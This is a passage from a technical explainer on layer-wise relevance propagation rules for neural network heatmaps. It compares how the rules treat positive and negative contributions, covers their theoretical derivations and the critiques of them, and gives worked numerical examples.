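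The experiment gives little guidance about the gamma rule as people use it. It tested only gamma values of 100 and 1,000, which limit the amplification at an active ReLU neuron to 1.02 and 1.002, so both are nearly equivalent to the z-plus rule.

### Shattered gradients

LRP-0 equals gradient times input in these networks, so its maps contain the gradient's noise. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi et al., 2017) describes how the gradient in a deep ReLU network varies so erratically from one input to the next that it locally resembles white noise.

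A ReLU has a slope of either 0 or 1, so the network's gradient stays the same while the same neurons are active and jumps when a neuron switches on or off. In their review of explanation methods, Samek and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the number of jumps can grow exponentially with depth. As an illustration, they ran consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell through VGG-16 and tracked the score for "barbell". The gradient changed much faster than the score, so a map based on it would flicker from frame to frame even when the score was nearly constant.

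A single neuron shows how favoring positive contributions removes these jumps. Suppose its inputs contribute 5, 3, −4 and −3.99. These sum to 0.01, so the neuron is barely active, and we assume its relevance is also 0.01. The table shows the relevance each input gets, rounded to three decimals.

| Rule | Input contributing 5 | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −4 | Input contributing −3.99 |
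|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | 3 | −4 | −3.99 |
| Gamma 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.019 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| Alpha2-beta1 | 0.013 | 0.008 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Z-plus | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

If the last contribution falls from −3.99 to −4.01, the sum becomes −0.01, the neuron switches off, and every entry in the table becomes zero. The neuron's activation changes by only 0.01, but under LRP-0, 16 units of relevance vanish from the layer below. Under the other rules, the change is at most a few hundredths.

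As the neuron's sum approaches zero, so does its relevance. Under LRP-0 the sum is also the denominator of the shares, so the shares grow as fast as the relevance shrinks. Their product stays the same until the neuron switches off, then drops to zero at once. Under z-plus the denominator is $P$, which is still 8 when the neuron switches off. The shares never exceed 1, so the relevance the neuron passes down fades to zero along with its own. Under the gamma rule the denominator is the neuron's sum plus $\gamma P$, which is 2 at that point for $\gamma = 0.25$. The relevance passed down also fades to zero, but more abruptly for smaller gamma.

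Gibaru and Nyiri derive the same contrast between LRP-0 and z-plus for networks of any layout. In their tests on VGG-16, imperceptible noise in the image changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5% and the maps from other rules by about 0.1% or less. They add that the map from any rule can still jump when a different input becomes the largest in a max-pooling window, because the relevance then moves to that input. Treating max-pooling as average pooling in the backward pass, as Montavon does, also removes this source of jumps.

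In formulas, the gamma rule replaces the slope of the ReLU with a ramp. Samek and colleagues write each relevance as an activation times a factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$, and derive how the factors of one layer follow from those of the layer above. With $P_k$ for the positive contributions to neuron $k$, including any positive bias, their equation becomes

$$c_j = \sum_k \left(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+\right) \frac{a_k}{a_k + \gamma P_k}\; c_k$$

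At $\gamma = 0$, the fraction is 1 for every active neuron, and the equation is the ordinary chain rule for gradients. For $\gamma > 0$, the fraction rises continuously from 0, when the neuron switches on, to $1/(1+\gamma)$, when nothing inhibits it.

Samek and colleagues compare this with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. LRP smooths in a single backward pass, so it takes much less computation. Besides smoothing, the equation enlarges the positive weights, whereas SmoothGrad favors neither sign. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that the equation can be read as a gradient biased toward positive values, similar to the older methods DeconvNet and Guided Backprop.

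### Why the lower layers in particular

If avoiding noise were the only aim, z-plus in every layer would be the obvious choice. For typical image classifiers, the developers of LRP prefer to change the rule with depth. Samek and colleagues, in their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, explain the usual division:

- In the very top layers they would use LRP-0. It treats both signs equally and follows the function closely, which works as long as the function is simple. Few layers lie between these neurons and the output, so little amplification has built up.
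- The epsilon rule suits the fully connected layers and the topmost convolutional ones. It drives the relevance of neurons with weak or contradictory inputs toward zero.
- The gamma or alpha-beta rule takes over in the lower convolutional layers, where the long stack of layers has made the function strongly nonlinear.

The epsilon rule also prevents the jump at a ReLU switch. With $\epsilon = 1$, the barely active neuron from the last table would send its inputs about 0.05, 0.03, −0.04 and −0.04. So noise alone is not a reason to prefer the gamma rule to the epsilon rule in the lower layers. The epsilon rule makes the map sparse because it absorbs nearly all the relevance of barely active neurons like this one and treats strongly active neurons almost as LRP-0 would, with the same balance between positive and negative shares. The gamma rule keeps all the relevance and changes the balance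 at every neuron that has inputs of both signs.

According to Samek and colleagues, it is hard in practice to tell whether each pixel had a positive or a negative effect after so many convolutions. They consider it more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels, and favoring positive contributions does this.

Suppose a neuron that detects an edge has three inputs on the bright side, with activations of 1 and weights of 1, and three on the dark side, with activations of 0.8 and weights of −1. Its sum is 0.6, and we assume its relevance is the same. LRP-0 assigns 1 to each bright input and −0.8 to each dark one, so the edge shows up as a red stripe beside a blue stripe that is nearly as strong. Z-plus assigns 0.2 to each bright input and nothing to the others, which leaves one pale red stripe. The gamma rule with γ = 0.25 assigns 0.56 to each bright input and −0.36 to each dark one,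 so both stripes are fainter than under LRP-0, and the blue one fades by a larger proportion.

In the layers nearest the image, these stripes are a pixel or two wide, and a map full of them looks grainy. A person reading the map wants to know that the edge mattered, and it helps little to know that its dark side was dark. In higher layers, neighboring neurons respond to larger things, and a negative contribution may come from an object that is evidence against the class, which is worth keeping. This seems to be the best reason to favor positive contributions only in the lower layers, although the difference between layers is a matter of degree and does not determine where to switch.

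File sizes provide some evidence that composites give simpler maps. Samek and colleagues saved heatmaps as compressed JPEG images, reasoning that a map with less information is easier for a person to interpret. On VGG-16, maps from an LRP composite averaged 1,828 bytes, compared with 5,795 for Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual one. On ResNet-50 the figures were 2,928 and 5,978. The comparison does not isolate the gamma rule, since the composite also contains other rules. File size is also a crude measure, because vague maps produce small files too. The smallest files, about 700 bytes, came from covering the image one large patch at a time, which indicates only the rough region that mattered.

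### Comparing setups on VGG-16

The most direct illustration is a set of maps in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019). They gave VGG-16 a photograph of a dog and a cat and used several setups to explain two of its outputs, "Bernese Mountain Dog" and "Tiger Cat".

| Rule in the fully connected layers | Rule in the convolutional layers | Result |
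|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | LRP-0 | An overly complex map that shows gradient shattering and hardly differs between the two classes |
| Alpha1-beta0 | Alpha1-beta0 | A smooth map that marks the same areas for both classes |
| LRP-0 or epsilon | Alpha1-beta0 | A map specific to the class, with local features such as the cat's fur pattern |
| LRP-0 or epsilon | Alpha1-beta0, with the flat rule in the lowest three | Also specific to the class, with coarser features |
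| LRP-0 or epsilon | Flat rule throughout | A coarse patch over the right animal |

The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs, regardless of their contributions. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using the alpha-beta rule in the lower layers avoids gradient shattering, but that the rule fails to localize the object when used in the upper layers. The second row of the table shows the problem with applying a positive-only rule throughout the network. Samek and colleagues make a milder form of the same criticism, that alpha1-beta0 tends to be somewhat too unselective on typical image classifiers. Since the gamma rule approaches alpha1-beta0 as gamma grows, a large gamma in every layer should have the same fault.

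The setup in the last row doesn't favor either sign in any layer, yet its map is still smooth and class-specific. A smooth map therefore doesn't require favoring positive contributions, only that the lower layers stop passing on large canceling relevances. Favoring positive contributions is one way to achieve this, and it gives more detail than the flat rule because it still uses the network's weights and activations to distribute relevance among the inputs in a patch.

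Montavon's tutorial code applies the same strategy with the gamma rule, setting gamma to 0.25 in convolutional layers 2 to 7. The convolutional layers above them use the epsilon rule, with $\epsilon$ set to a quarter of the root mean square of each layer's sums.

The photograph in the tutorial shows a castle on a street, and "castle" is the network's highest-scoring class. The map marks the castle's outline in red. A traffic sign and a roof at the left are blue, so this composite keeps some negative relevance and still gives a readable map. Montavon also shows the relevance at four depths, and its detail becomes finer toward the input image.

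None of this determines the value of gamma. The tutorial uses 0.25 for VGG-16, which gives an amplification limit of 9, and 0.1 for the digit network, which gives a limit of 21. Samek and colleagues treat the choice as empirical. They suggest searching over combinations of rules and parameters when a task has an objective measure of explanation quality, and they warn that the usual composite may not suit other networks. For example, the epsilon rule worked well on a convolutional text classifier, and alpha1-beta0 worked well when researchers used relevance to decide which parts of an image network to prune.

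## Whether the rules follow from a theory

Besides the practical argument that favoring positive contributions reduces noise, the developers of LRP make a theoretical one, that z-plus and the gamma rule follow from ordinary calculus. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) observed that people had chosen among LRP rules mostly by heuristics, and derived z-plus from a method they named deep Taylor decomposition. Samek and colleagues write that, in light of this method, the rules "no longer appear to be heuristically defined". If they are right, the derivation gives a reason to trust z-plus that does not depend on how its maps look.

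### One expansion for each neuron

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by taking its value at a reference point and adding, for each input, the slope at that point times the input's change from it. If the function is zero at the reference point (a root point), these products add up to the function's value, exactly if the function is linear between the two points and approximately otherwise. Each product can then serve as the relevance of one input. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects buildings, for which a good root point is the same photograph with the building blurred and the surroundings unchanged, so that the relevance is assigned to the building.

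A single expansion for a whole deep network works badly, because the search for a root is slow and can fail, and the slopes are noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition makes a separate expansion for each neuron instead:

1. Model the neuron's relevance as a function of the activations below it, $R_k = c_k \max(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k)$, where $c_k$ is a positive constant. For the output neuron, $c_k$ is 1.
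2. Find a root point $\tilde{a}$, a set of activations at which the neuron is just about to switch off.
3. Expand the function there. An active ReLU is linear, so there are no higher-order terms, and input $j$ gets $(a_j - \tilde{a}_j)\, w_{jk}\, c_k$.
4. Add up what each input gets from all the neurons above it, write the total as $a_j c_j$, and repeat one layer down.

The last step assumes that $c_j$ hardly changes with the activations. Samek and colleagues argue that this holds for z-plus because $a_j$ is only one term within two nested sums, which dilute its effect on $c_j$. Montavon and colleagues also replaced the constant with a small model trained to predict each relevance. On a network for handwritten digits, the trained model and the constant gave maps of similar quality.

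### Where the root point lies

To find a root, start at the actual activations and move in some direction $v$ until the neuron's sum reaches zero, so that $\tilde{a}_j = a_j - t v_j$ for some step length $t$. Solving for $t$ and substituting it into step 3 gives

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{v_j w_{jk}}{\sum_j v_j w_{jk}}\, R_k$$

The direction therefore determines the rule:

- $v_j = a_j$ lowers every input by the same fraction and gives LRP-0.
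- $v_j = a_j$ for inputs with positive weights, and zero for the rest, lowers only the inputs that excite the neuron. The shares become $a_j w_{jk}^+ / \sum_j a_j w_{jk}^+$, which is z-plus.
- $v_j = a_j(1 + \gamma \cdot 1[w_{jk} \ge 0])$, where the bracket is 1 for weights of zero or more and 0 otherwise, lowers every input but lowers the exciting ones $1+\gamma$ times as fast. This is the gamma rule.
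- $v_j = w_{jk}$ goes straight to the nearest root, which means raising the inputs with negative weights. The shares are proportional to the squared weights, so this is the w-squared rule.

The framework requires biases of zero or less. Removing all the excitation then switches the neuron off, so the z-plus search always finds a root. When a trained network has positive biases, Montavon and colleagues treat them as extra neurons that receive relevance.

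The example neuron from earlier has activations 1, 3, 2 and 1 and weights 5, 1, −2 and −2, and its sum and relevance are both 2. For z-plus, the positive contributions must fall from a total of 8 to 6, so the first two activations shrink by a quarter.

| Rule | Root point | Distance from the actual activations | Relevances |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3.87 | 5, 3, −4, −2 |
| Gamma 0.25 | 0.375, 1.125, 1, 0.5 | 2.27 | 3.125, 1.875, −2, −1 |
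| Gamma 1 | 0.6, 1.8, 1.6, 0.8 | 1.34 | 2, 1.2, −0.8, −0.4 |
| Z-plus | 0.75, 2.25, 2, 1 | 0.79 | 1.25, 0.75, 0, 0 |
| W-squared | 0.71, 2.94, 2.12, 1.12 | 0.34 | 1.47, 0.06, 0.24, 0.24 |

The relevances in the first four rows match those from the formulas, so the derivation works at a single neuron. The distances seem to support favoring positive contributions, because raising gamma moves the root closer to the actual activations. Samek and colleagues attribute the noise of LRP-0 to its root at the origin, which is so far from the activations that it brings irrelevant factors into the explanation.

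The w-squared rule uses the nearest root, and it gives positive relevance to the two inhibiting inputs because raising them would also switch the neuron off. That root's activations are all positive in this example, so a ReLU network could in principle produce them. Montavon and colleagues did not use this rule in the hidden layers because the nearest root can have negative activations at other neurons, and finding the nearest root without negative activations is hard in general. Instead, they searched along a line segment that they chose for convenience and that is sure to contain a root. The z-plus root is the nearest one only on that segment.

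### Why alpha2-beta1 has no such derivation

Samek and colleagues list the alpha-beta rule as one that deep Taylor decomposition does not yield, except at the setting alpha1-beta0. One can see why by working backward. Step 3 ties each relevance to one value of $\tilde{a}_j$, so a rule that fixes the relevances also fixes the root point. For a neuron without a bias, with positive contributions summing to $P$ and negative ones to $-N$, alpha2-beta1 requires

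$$\tilde{a}_j = a_j\left(\frac{2N}{P} - 1\right) \text{ if } w_{jk} > 0, \qquad \tilde{a}_j = a_j\left(2 - \frac{P}{N}\right) \text{ if } w_{jk} < 0$$

Both factors are negative whenever $P$ is more than twice $N$. With contributions of 5, 3 and −1, the activations at the root point would be −0.75 times the original values for the first two inputs and −6 times the original value for the third, but a ReLU network cannot produce negative activations.

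At more heavily inhibited neurons, alpha2-beta1 does have an admissible root. On the example neuron, it is the root for a gamma of 0.5. But no derivation covers all the neurons of a layer. Samek and colleagues argue for the rule on empirical grounds, saying that it gives "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps" and can show contradicting evidence.

### The same formula from a random walk

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, arrived at the z-plus formula without a Taylor expansion. To locate objects with an image classifier, they started from a winner-take-all model of human visual attention, in which neurons compete within each layer. Their method, Excitation Backprop, makes this competition random. A walk starts at the output neuron for a class and moves down one layer at a time. From each neuron, it moves to an input with a positive weight,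 with probability proportional to that input's contribution. A neuron's relevance is the probability that the walk passes through it. From the example neuron, the walk moves to the first input with probability 5/8 and to the second with 3/8, the same shares as under z-plus.

Zhang and colleagues assume that activations are never negative and that a neuron's activation rises with the confidence that its feature is present. Given the first assumption, an input with a negative weight can only inhibit, so they exclude it from the competition. Two groups reached the same formula from different starting points, which lends it some support. But the exclusion does not follow from the probabilities alone. A walk that chose inputs by the absolute size of their contributions would be just as valid mathematically, and it would often step to inhibiting inputs.

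The basic version also had trouble telling objects apart. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "elephant" marked the zebra too. Zhang and colleagues therefore added an imaginary "non-elephant" output, whose weights are those of the elephant output with the signs reversed, and subtracted its map from the first. In the top layer, this amounts to the alpha-beta formula with alpha and beta both equal to 1. So they brought the negative weights back at the top and kept the positive-only rule below. (They also set any negative values in the final map to zero.)

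### The objection to deep Taylor decomposition

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the method gives the rules no real support. A ReLU network is linear only within regions where the same neurons stay active, so an expansion without higher-order terms is valid only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge these regions. A root point for one layer must still lie where the rest of the network, up to the output, is linear.

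They then ask what happens to the root point $\tilde{a}$ when the input changes slightly. If the function to expand is a single activation $a$, with actual value $a_0$, its relevance is $a - \tilde{a}$. To continue one layer down, we need the slope of this relevance, which is $1 - d\tilde{a}/da$.

If the root point doesn't move when the input changes slightly, the slope is 1, the same as the function's own slope. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points in every layer are locally constant in this way, the final map is the network's gradient times the difference between the input and its root point. Locally constant root points, such as LRP-0's root at the origin, do not favor positive contributions.

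Now let the root point move with the input, for example $\tilde{a} = a_0 - 1 + m(a - a_0)$. At the actual input $a_0$, the root point is $a_0 - 1$ for every $m$, so the relevance is always 1. But the slope of the relevance is $1 - m$, which is 0 for $m = 1$ and −10 for $m = 11$, and the layers below get completely different relevances. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one can justify any explanation by choosing how the root points move. The roots for z-plus and gamma move with the activations, so this criticism applies to both rules.

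Deep Taylor decomposition also requires the relevance to be zero at the root point and the activations there to be non-negative. These requirements exclude some rules, including alpha2-beta1 at lightly inhibited neurons, but they leave a lot of freedom in choosing the root point. On the example neuron, raising the third activation from 2 to 3 switches the neuron off. This root is admissible, yet it gives all of the relevance to an inhibiting input.

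Treating $c_k$ as a constant is another weak point. Suppose a neuron with activation 2 feeds an output neuron through a weight of 1, and another input contributes −1 there, so the output neuron has activation and relevance 1. Z-plus passes all of this relevance to the lower neuron, so $c_k$ is 0.5 and the model of its relevance is $0.5\,a_k$. If we lower $a_k$ and recompute, the relevance is $a_k - 1$, which has twice the slope and reaches zero at $a_k = 1$ instead of 0. Real neurons have many more inputs, and the dilution argument of Samek and colleagues relies on that. But moving to a root point changes activations that many neurons share, so the changes can add up. Sixt and Landgraf accept the constant as a local approximation if the root point stays in the same linear region.

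They tested whether each root point lies in the same linear region as the input, in which case the network's gradients at the two points must be equal. They built a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases, and computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs. No rule they tried gave matching gradients at all root points, and the gamma rule with gamma set to 1 did so at only 38.7%. At about 14% of the root points for this rule, the network's output was the same as at the input, so those points can hardly explain the output.

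The network was tiny and untrained, so the result is a valid counterexample but does not show how often root points fail in VGG-16. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they can have far more regions. Their pseudocode also computes the step length from a neuron's relevance instead of its activation. Below the top layer, this can put the tested point away from the true root, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The more serious problem is that no mechanism keeps root points inside the region.

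Sixt and Landgraf considered replacing the ReLU with a smooth function, which has no separate linear regions, but each layer would then add a higher-order derivative. They also point out that no set of axioms singles out deep Taylor decomposition. By contrast, Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing a payoff among players, are the only division that satisfies a particular set of four axioms.

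A last experiment tests whether having a derivation makes a rule's explanations useful in practice. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple geometric objects and made 1,000 alpha1-beta0 maps for the correct answers. The maps highlighted different objects when the question changed, but looked the same when a wrong answer to the same question was explained instead. If someone altered such a network to answer "sphere" instead of "cube", the maps would not reveal the change.

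None of this changes the formulas. Z-plus still conserves relevance, and the limits on amplification still hold, because both properties follow from the shares of relevance the rules assign, not from a Taylor expansion. But z-plus and gamma can no longer be said to decompose the network's function in a sense that rival rules do not.

### Relevance as the flow closest to a reference

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri proposed a different theoretical basis for the rules. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections. A flow is admissible if it delivers the output score and conserves relevance at every hidden neuron. They compute a reference value for each connection from the forward pass, then look for the admissible flow closest to these values.

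They measure closeness by relative entropy. For two sets of shares $p$ and $q$, this is $\sum_j p_j \ln(p_j / q_j)$, which is zero if the shares are identical and positive otherwise. At each neuron, they compare the flow's shares with the reference's, using absolute values, and weight the result by the absolute relevance passing through the neuron. They treat a flow whose pattern of signs conflicts with the reference as infinitely far from it.

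In the example neuron, the z-plus reference shares for the two exciting inputs are 5/8 and 3/8. A flow that sends one unit to each input has a relative entropy of $2\,(0.5 \ln 0.8 + 0.5 \ln 1.33)$, or about 0.06. The z-plus flow of 1.25 and 0.75 has a relative entropy of zero.

The theorem states that exactly one admissible flow minimizes this quantity, that the minimum is zero, and that the minimizing flow copies the reference's shares at every neuron. The known rules correspond to different references:

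| Reference | Rule |
|---|---|
| All contributions, with their signs | LRP-0 |
| Positive contributions only | Z-plus |
| Positive and negative contributions, normalized separately and weighted by alpha and −beta | Alpha-beta |

The gamma rule fits as well, with the contributions from the altered weights as its reference.

The minimum is always zero, so conservation never conflicts with closeness to the reference. Copying the reference's shares from the top down conserves relevance automatically. Any rule whose shares add up to 1 at every neuron is therefore optimal for its own reference, even the flat rule, whose reference is the same number on every connection. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem "does not select a canonical reference" and does not guarantee a faithful map. They test faithfulness separately.

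The result still helps identify where the rules' properties come from. Conservation is a constraint that all the rules share, and the reference alone determines how each rule treats positive and negative contributions. The minimization also leads to the repaired version of alpha2-beta1, because the unrepaired version's flow is inadmissible when it fails to conserve relevance.

Z-plus has one mathematical advantage over the signed rules. When the reference has no negative numbers, the relative entropy compares two random walks from the output down to the pixels, much like the walk in Excitation Backprop. The formula can be extended to signed references, but the extension has no such interpretation. Z-plus is therefore easier to reason about, but this isn't evidence that inhibition is unimportant to the network.

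Even if one commits to positive contributions, z-plus is not the only rule that follows. Gibaru and Nyiri also compared the amount on each connection, instead of the shares at each neuron, and got a new rule, Sinkhorn relevance propagation. In their example, an input contributes 1 to each of two hidden neurons, which contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. Z-plus sends 4 units of relevance through the first hidden neuron because it splits the output's relevance using only the last layer. The new rule balances both layers and sends 3.33. Its drawback is that it can give different results for networks that compute the same function. Multiplying the first hidden neuron's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the function unchanged but raises the 3.33 to 4.29, while z-plus still sends 4.

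### Whether either theory favors positive contributions

In both theories, the preference for positive contributions is an assumption. Montavon and colleagues define a heatmap as positive if no pixel has negative relevance, and explain that this requires assuming the model contains no contradictory evidence. They call a heatmap consistent if it is both positive and conservative, and prove that z-plus gives consistent heatmaps for a network with one hidden layer. But they note that spreading the relevance evenly over all pixels, or giving all of it to the first pixel, would also be consistent. In the entropy theorem, the choice of reference introduces the same assumption.

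The root points at least show what each rule measures. LRP-0 compares the neuron's inputs with no input at all. Z-plus measures how much excitation the neuron could lose before switching off, if the inhibition stayed the same. The z-plus comparison is like blurring the building and leaving its surroundings alone. It makes sense for a neuron whose excitatory inputs respond to the object and whose inhibitory inputs respond to something else.

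It makes less sense for an edge detector, the typical neuron of the lower layers. The one from the previous section has three inputs of 1 with weight 1 on the bright side, and three inputs of 0.8 with weight −1 on the dark side. Blurring the edge would bring all six inputs to 0.9 and switch the neuron off. If this blurred input is the root point, each of the six inputs gets a relevance of 0.1, so both sides of the edge contribute equally to the activation, whereas z-plus gives the dark side no relevance. Montavon and colleagues noticed relevance on both sides of the outline in their own map of a volcano (where the first layer used a different rule), and remarked that the network needs both sides to detect the edge.

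## The case for keeping negative evidence in the map

Applying z-plus in every layer leaves no negative relevance in the map of a positive score, so a blank area is ambiguous. The network may not have used the area, or the area may have counted heavily against the class. The main reason to keep negative evidence in the map is to let someone checking a doubtful prediction tell these cases apart. The usual rule for keeping it is alpha2-beta1.

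### Why alpha2-beta1 became a usual setting

Bach and colleagues weighted positive and negative contributions separately so that the user could decide how much each counts. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) write in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that Bach and colleagues chose an alpha of 2 and a beta of 1 to get usable heatmaps, reasoning that a ReLU neuron fires only when its input is positive. Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024) report in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that Bach and colleagues found the maps sharp at these values.

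Excitation exceeds inhibition in any active ReLU neuron, which is a reason to give positive contributions more total weight than negative ones. Every choice of beta does this, because alpha is always larger by 1. The argument therefore gives no particular reason to choose a beta of 1, which sets the negative total at half the positive one however strongly the neuron was inhibited.

### How to read a negative region

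A blue region lowered the score on balance, but the colors are harder to interpret than they seem because signs multiply along each path to the output.

Dropping inhibition hides some of the evidence for a class along with the evidence against it. Suppose only one neuron inhibits a classifier's "husky" score, and that neuron responds to wolves. Gray fur excites the wolf neuron, and a dog collar inhibits it without switching it off. If the husky score has a relevance of 1, alpha2-beta1 gives the wolf neuron −1, which then passes −2 to the fur and +1 to the collar. The collar's positive relevance makes sense because without the collar, the wolf neuron would be more active and the husky score lower. Z-plus gives the wolf neuron no relevance, so the collar gets none through it.

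Under the alpha2-beta1 rule, positive and negative relevance mix quickly from layer to layer. If every neuron has contributions of both signs, each positive unit of relevance becomes two positive units and one negative unit in the layer below, and each negative unit becomes two negative units and one positive unit. Before any of them cancel, one positive unit at the output becomes 5 positive and 4 negative units after two layers, and 365 positive and 364 negative units after six. Only 64 of those 365 positive units come through purely excitatory paths, while the other 301 come through paths with two, four or six inhibitory steps. A red pixel in a deep alpha2-beta1 map may therefore mark something that excited the class or something that inhibited one of its inhibitors, and the map doesn't show which.

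### A forecast made of opposing terms

The objection to favoring positive contributions is strongest in regression, where a network predicts a quantity such as a temperature instead of choosing a class. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested it on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as the standard small example of chaotic weather-like behavior. The first equation is

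$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10\,(y - x)$$

so $y$ pulls $x$ up while $x$ pulls itself down. At $x = 5$ and $y = 6$ the two terms are +60 and −50, and $x$ grows at a rate of 10. If a single neuron computed this rate, LRP-0 would assign 60 to $y$ and −50 to $x$, the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ would assign 30 and −20, and z-plus would assign 10 and 0. The z-plus result suggests that the current value of $x$ hardly matters. If we swap the values, the rate is −10, and z-plus assigns all of it to $y$, the one term that pushed the rate up.

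Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the state a quarter of a time unit ahead, and its forecasts were almost perfect (R² = 0.9999). Because the true equations are known, they could compute how each forecast variable responds to each current one without using the network. They multiplied these responses by the current state to get a physical reference for LRP, which likewise weights a response by the input's value. One LRP setup used the epsilon rule in every layer. Two others replaced it in the penultimate layer only, one with the gamma rule and the other with alpha1-beta0.

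Methods agreed well with the physical reference built to match them. They got the direction of influence right in 90% to 100% of cases, although this test is lenient, since mismatched methods still reached 65% to 76%. The sizes of their attributions had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference, a range that excludes alpha1-beta0. A second comparison used the network's own gradient times input:

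| Rule in the penultimate layer | Correlation with gradient times input | Correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gamma | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Alpha1-beta0 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Higgs and colleagues argue that weather and climate reflect a balance of competing tendencies, such as forcing and dissipation, so amplifying only the positive side can distort the explanation. In their maps, alpha1-beta0 gave too much weight to states in which the predicted variables were increasing. They recommend against alpha1-beta0 for any regression target that can be positive or negative.

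Their results support the objection to alpha1-beta0 but provide little evidence against the gamma rule, which did as well as epsilon. The experiment also changed the rule in only one layer, near the output of a small dense network, whereas the composites usually used for images favor positive contributions near the input.

Higgs and colleagues concede that rules that favor positive contributions may suit questions about extremes, such as which inputs drove a heatwave or heavy rainfall. They cite a network that estimates radar reflectivity from satellite images. Its developers used alpha1-beta0, which Higgs and colleagues consider a natural choice because the output is never negative and the highest values are the ones of interest.

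### Three attempts to fix the balance

Several researchers agree that alpha1-beta0 discards too much but also find alpha2-beta1 unsatisfactory. In *Relative Attributing Propagation*, Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to positive and negative relevance falling on the same neurons. A strongly active neuron contributes heavily both to the neurons it excites and to those it inhibits, so it collects large relevances of both signs. When they computed the positive and negative parts separately for a photograph of a dog, both were concentrated on the same parts of the dog. Adding them together canceled most of the relevance and left red and blue spots scattered close together.

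Their method, Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP), ranks neurons by how much they influenced the result in either direction:

1. At the top layer it splits the relevance by signed contribution, then takes absolute values and rescales them to the original total.
2. In each layer below, the exciting inputs of a neuron share its relevance as under z-plus. The inhibiting inputs share an extra amount, which is the neuron's relevance times $N/(P+N)$, where $P$ and $N$ are the sizes of its total excitation and inhibition. This extra amount has the same sign as the neuron's relevance.
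3. RAP adds up the extra amounts and subtracts them in equal parts from all active neurons in the layer, which restores conservation and pushes the least influential neurons below zero.

The other two proposals change only the denominator. Relative absolute magnitude LRP (absLRP), from Vukadin and colleagues, keeps the positive contributions but divides them by the absolute value of the neuron's whole sum:

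$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\left|\sum_j z_{jk}\right| + \epsilon}\, R_k$$

Relative LRP (R-LRP), from Nyiri and Gibaru, the same two researchers who later proposed the entropy theorem, keeps both signs and divides by $M$, the number of inputs to the neuron. For a fully connected layer this gives

$$R_j = \frac{1}{M} \sum_k z_{jk}\, R_k$$

The table shows all three applied to the earlier example neuron, which has a relevance of 2. The RAP calculation treats the four inputs as the only active neurons in their layer.

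| Rule | Input contributing 5 | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −4 | Input contributing −2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | 3 | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| Alpha2-beta1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.33 | −0.67 | 2 |
| RAP | 1.04 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 2 |
| absLRP | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| R-LRP | 2.5 | 1.5 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

RAP gives positive relevance to both inhibiting inputs. If a fifth input excited the neuron weakly, with a contribution of 0.2, RAP would give it about −0.12. Blue in a RAP map therefore means "relatively unimportant", and strong evidence against the class can show up as red. Nam and colleagues report that the object appears red and the background blue in their maps, and that RAP beat earlier methods by a sizable margin in localization and pixel-removal tests. But RAP gets this separation by giving up the usual meaning of the sign, so it does not help someone looking for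 evidence against the class. Vukadin and colleagues also object that subtracting the excess in equal parts is arbitrary.

Vukadin and colleagues begin their argument for absLRP with a toy network that has two inputs of 1 and two hidden neurons, whose activations add up to the output. The first hidden neuron gets contributions of 2 and −1. The second gets −1 and 2 in one version of the network and −5 and 6 in another. The activations are the same in both versions, and alpha1-beta0 gives the two inputs equal relevance in each. Vukadin and colleagues consider this wrong for the second version, where the contributions to the second neuron are much larger. In that version, absLRP gives the second input three times as much relevance as the first.

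The example also shows a weakness in absLRP. Assuming ReLU neurons, setting the first input to zero in the second version raises the output from 2 to 6, so that input counts against the output. LRP-0 gives the inputs −3 and 5, and the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ gives −0.33 and 2.33. AbsLRP gives the first input positive relevance. So does alpha2-beta1, which assigns 1 to each input because its beta stays the same when the inhibition is stronger. Alpha2-beta1 can therefore miss the counter-evidence that people use it to find, while the gamma rule with a small gamma detects it here.

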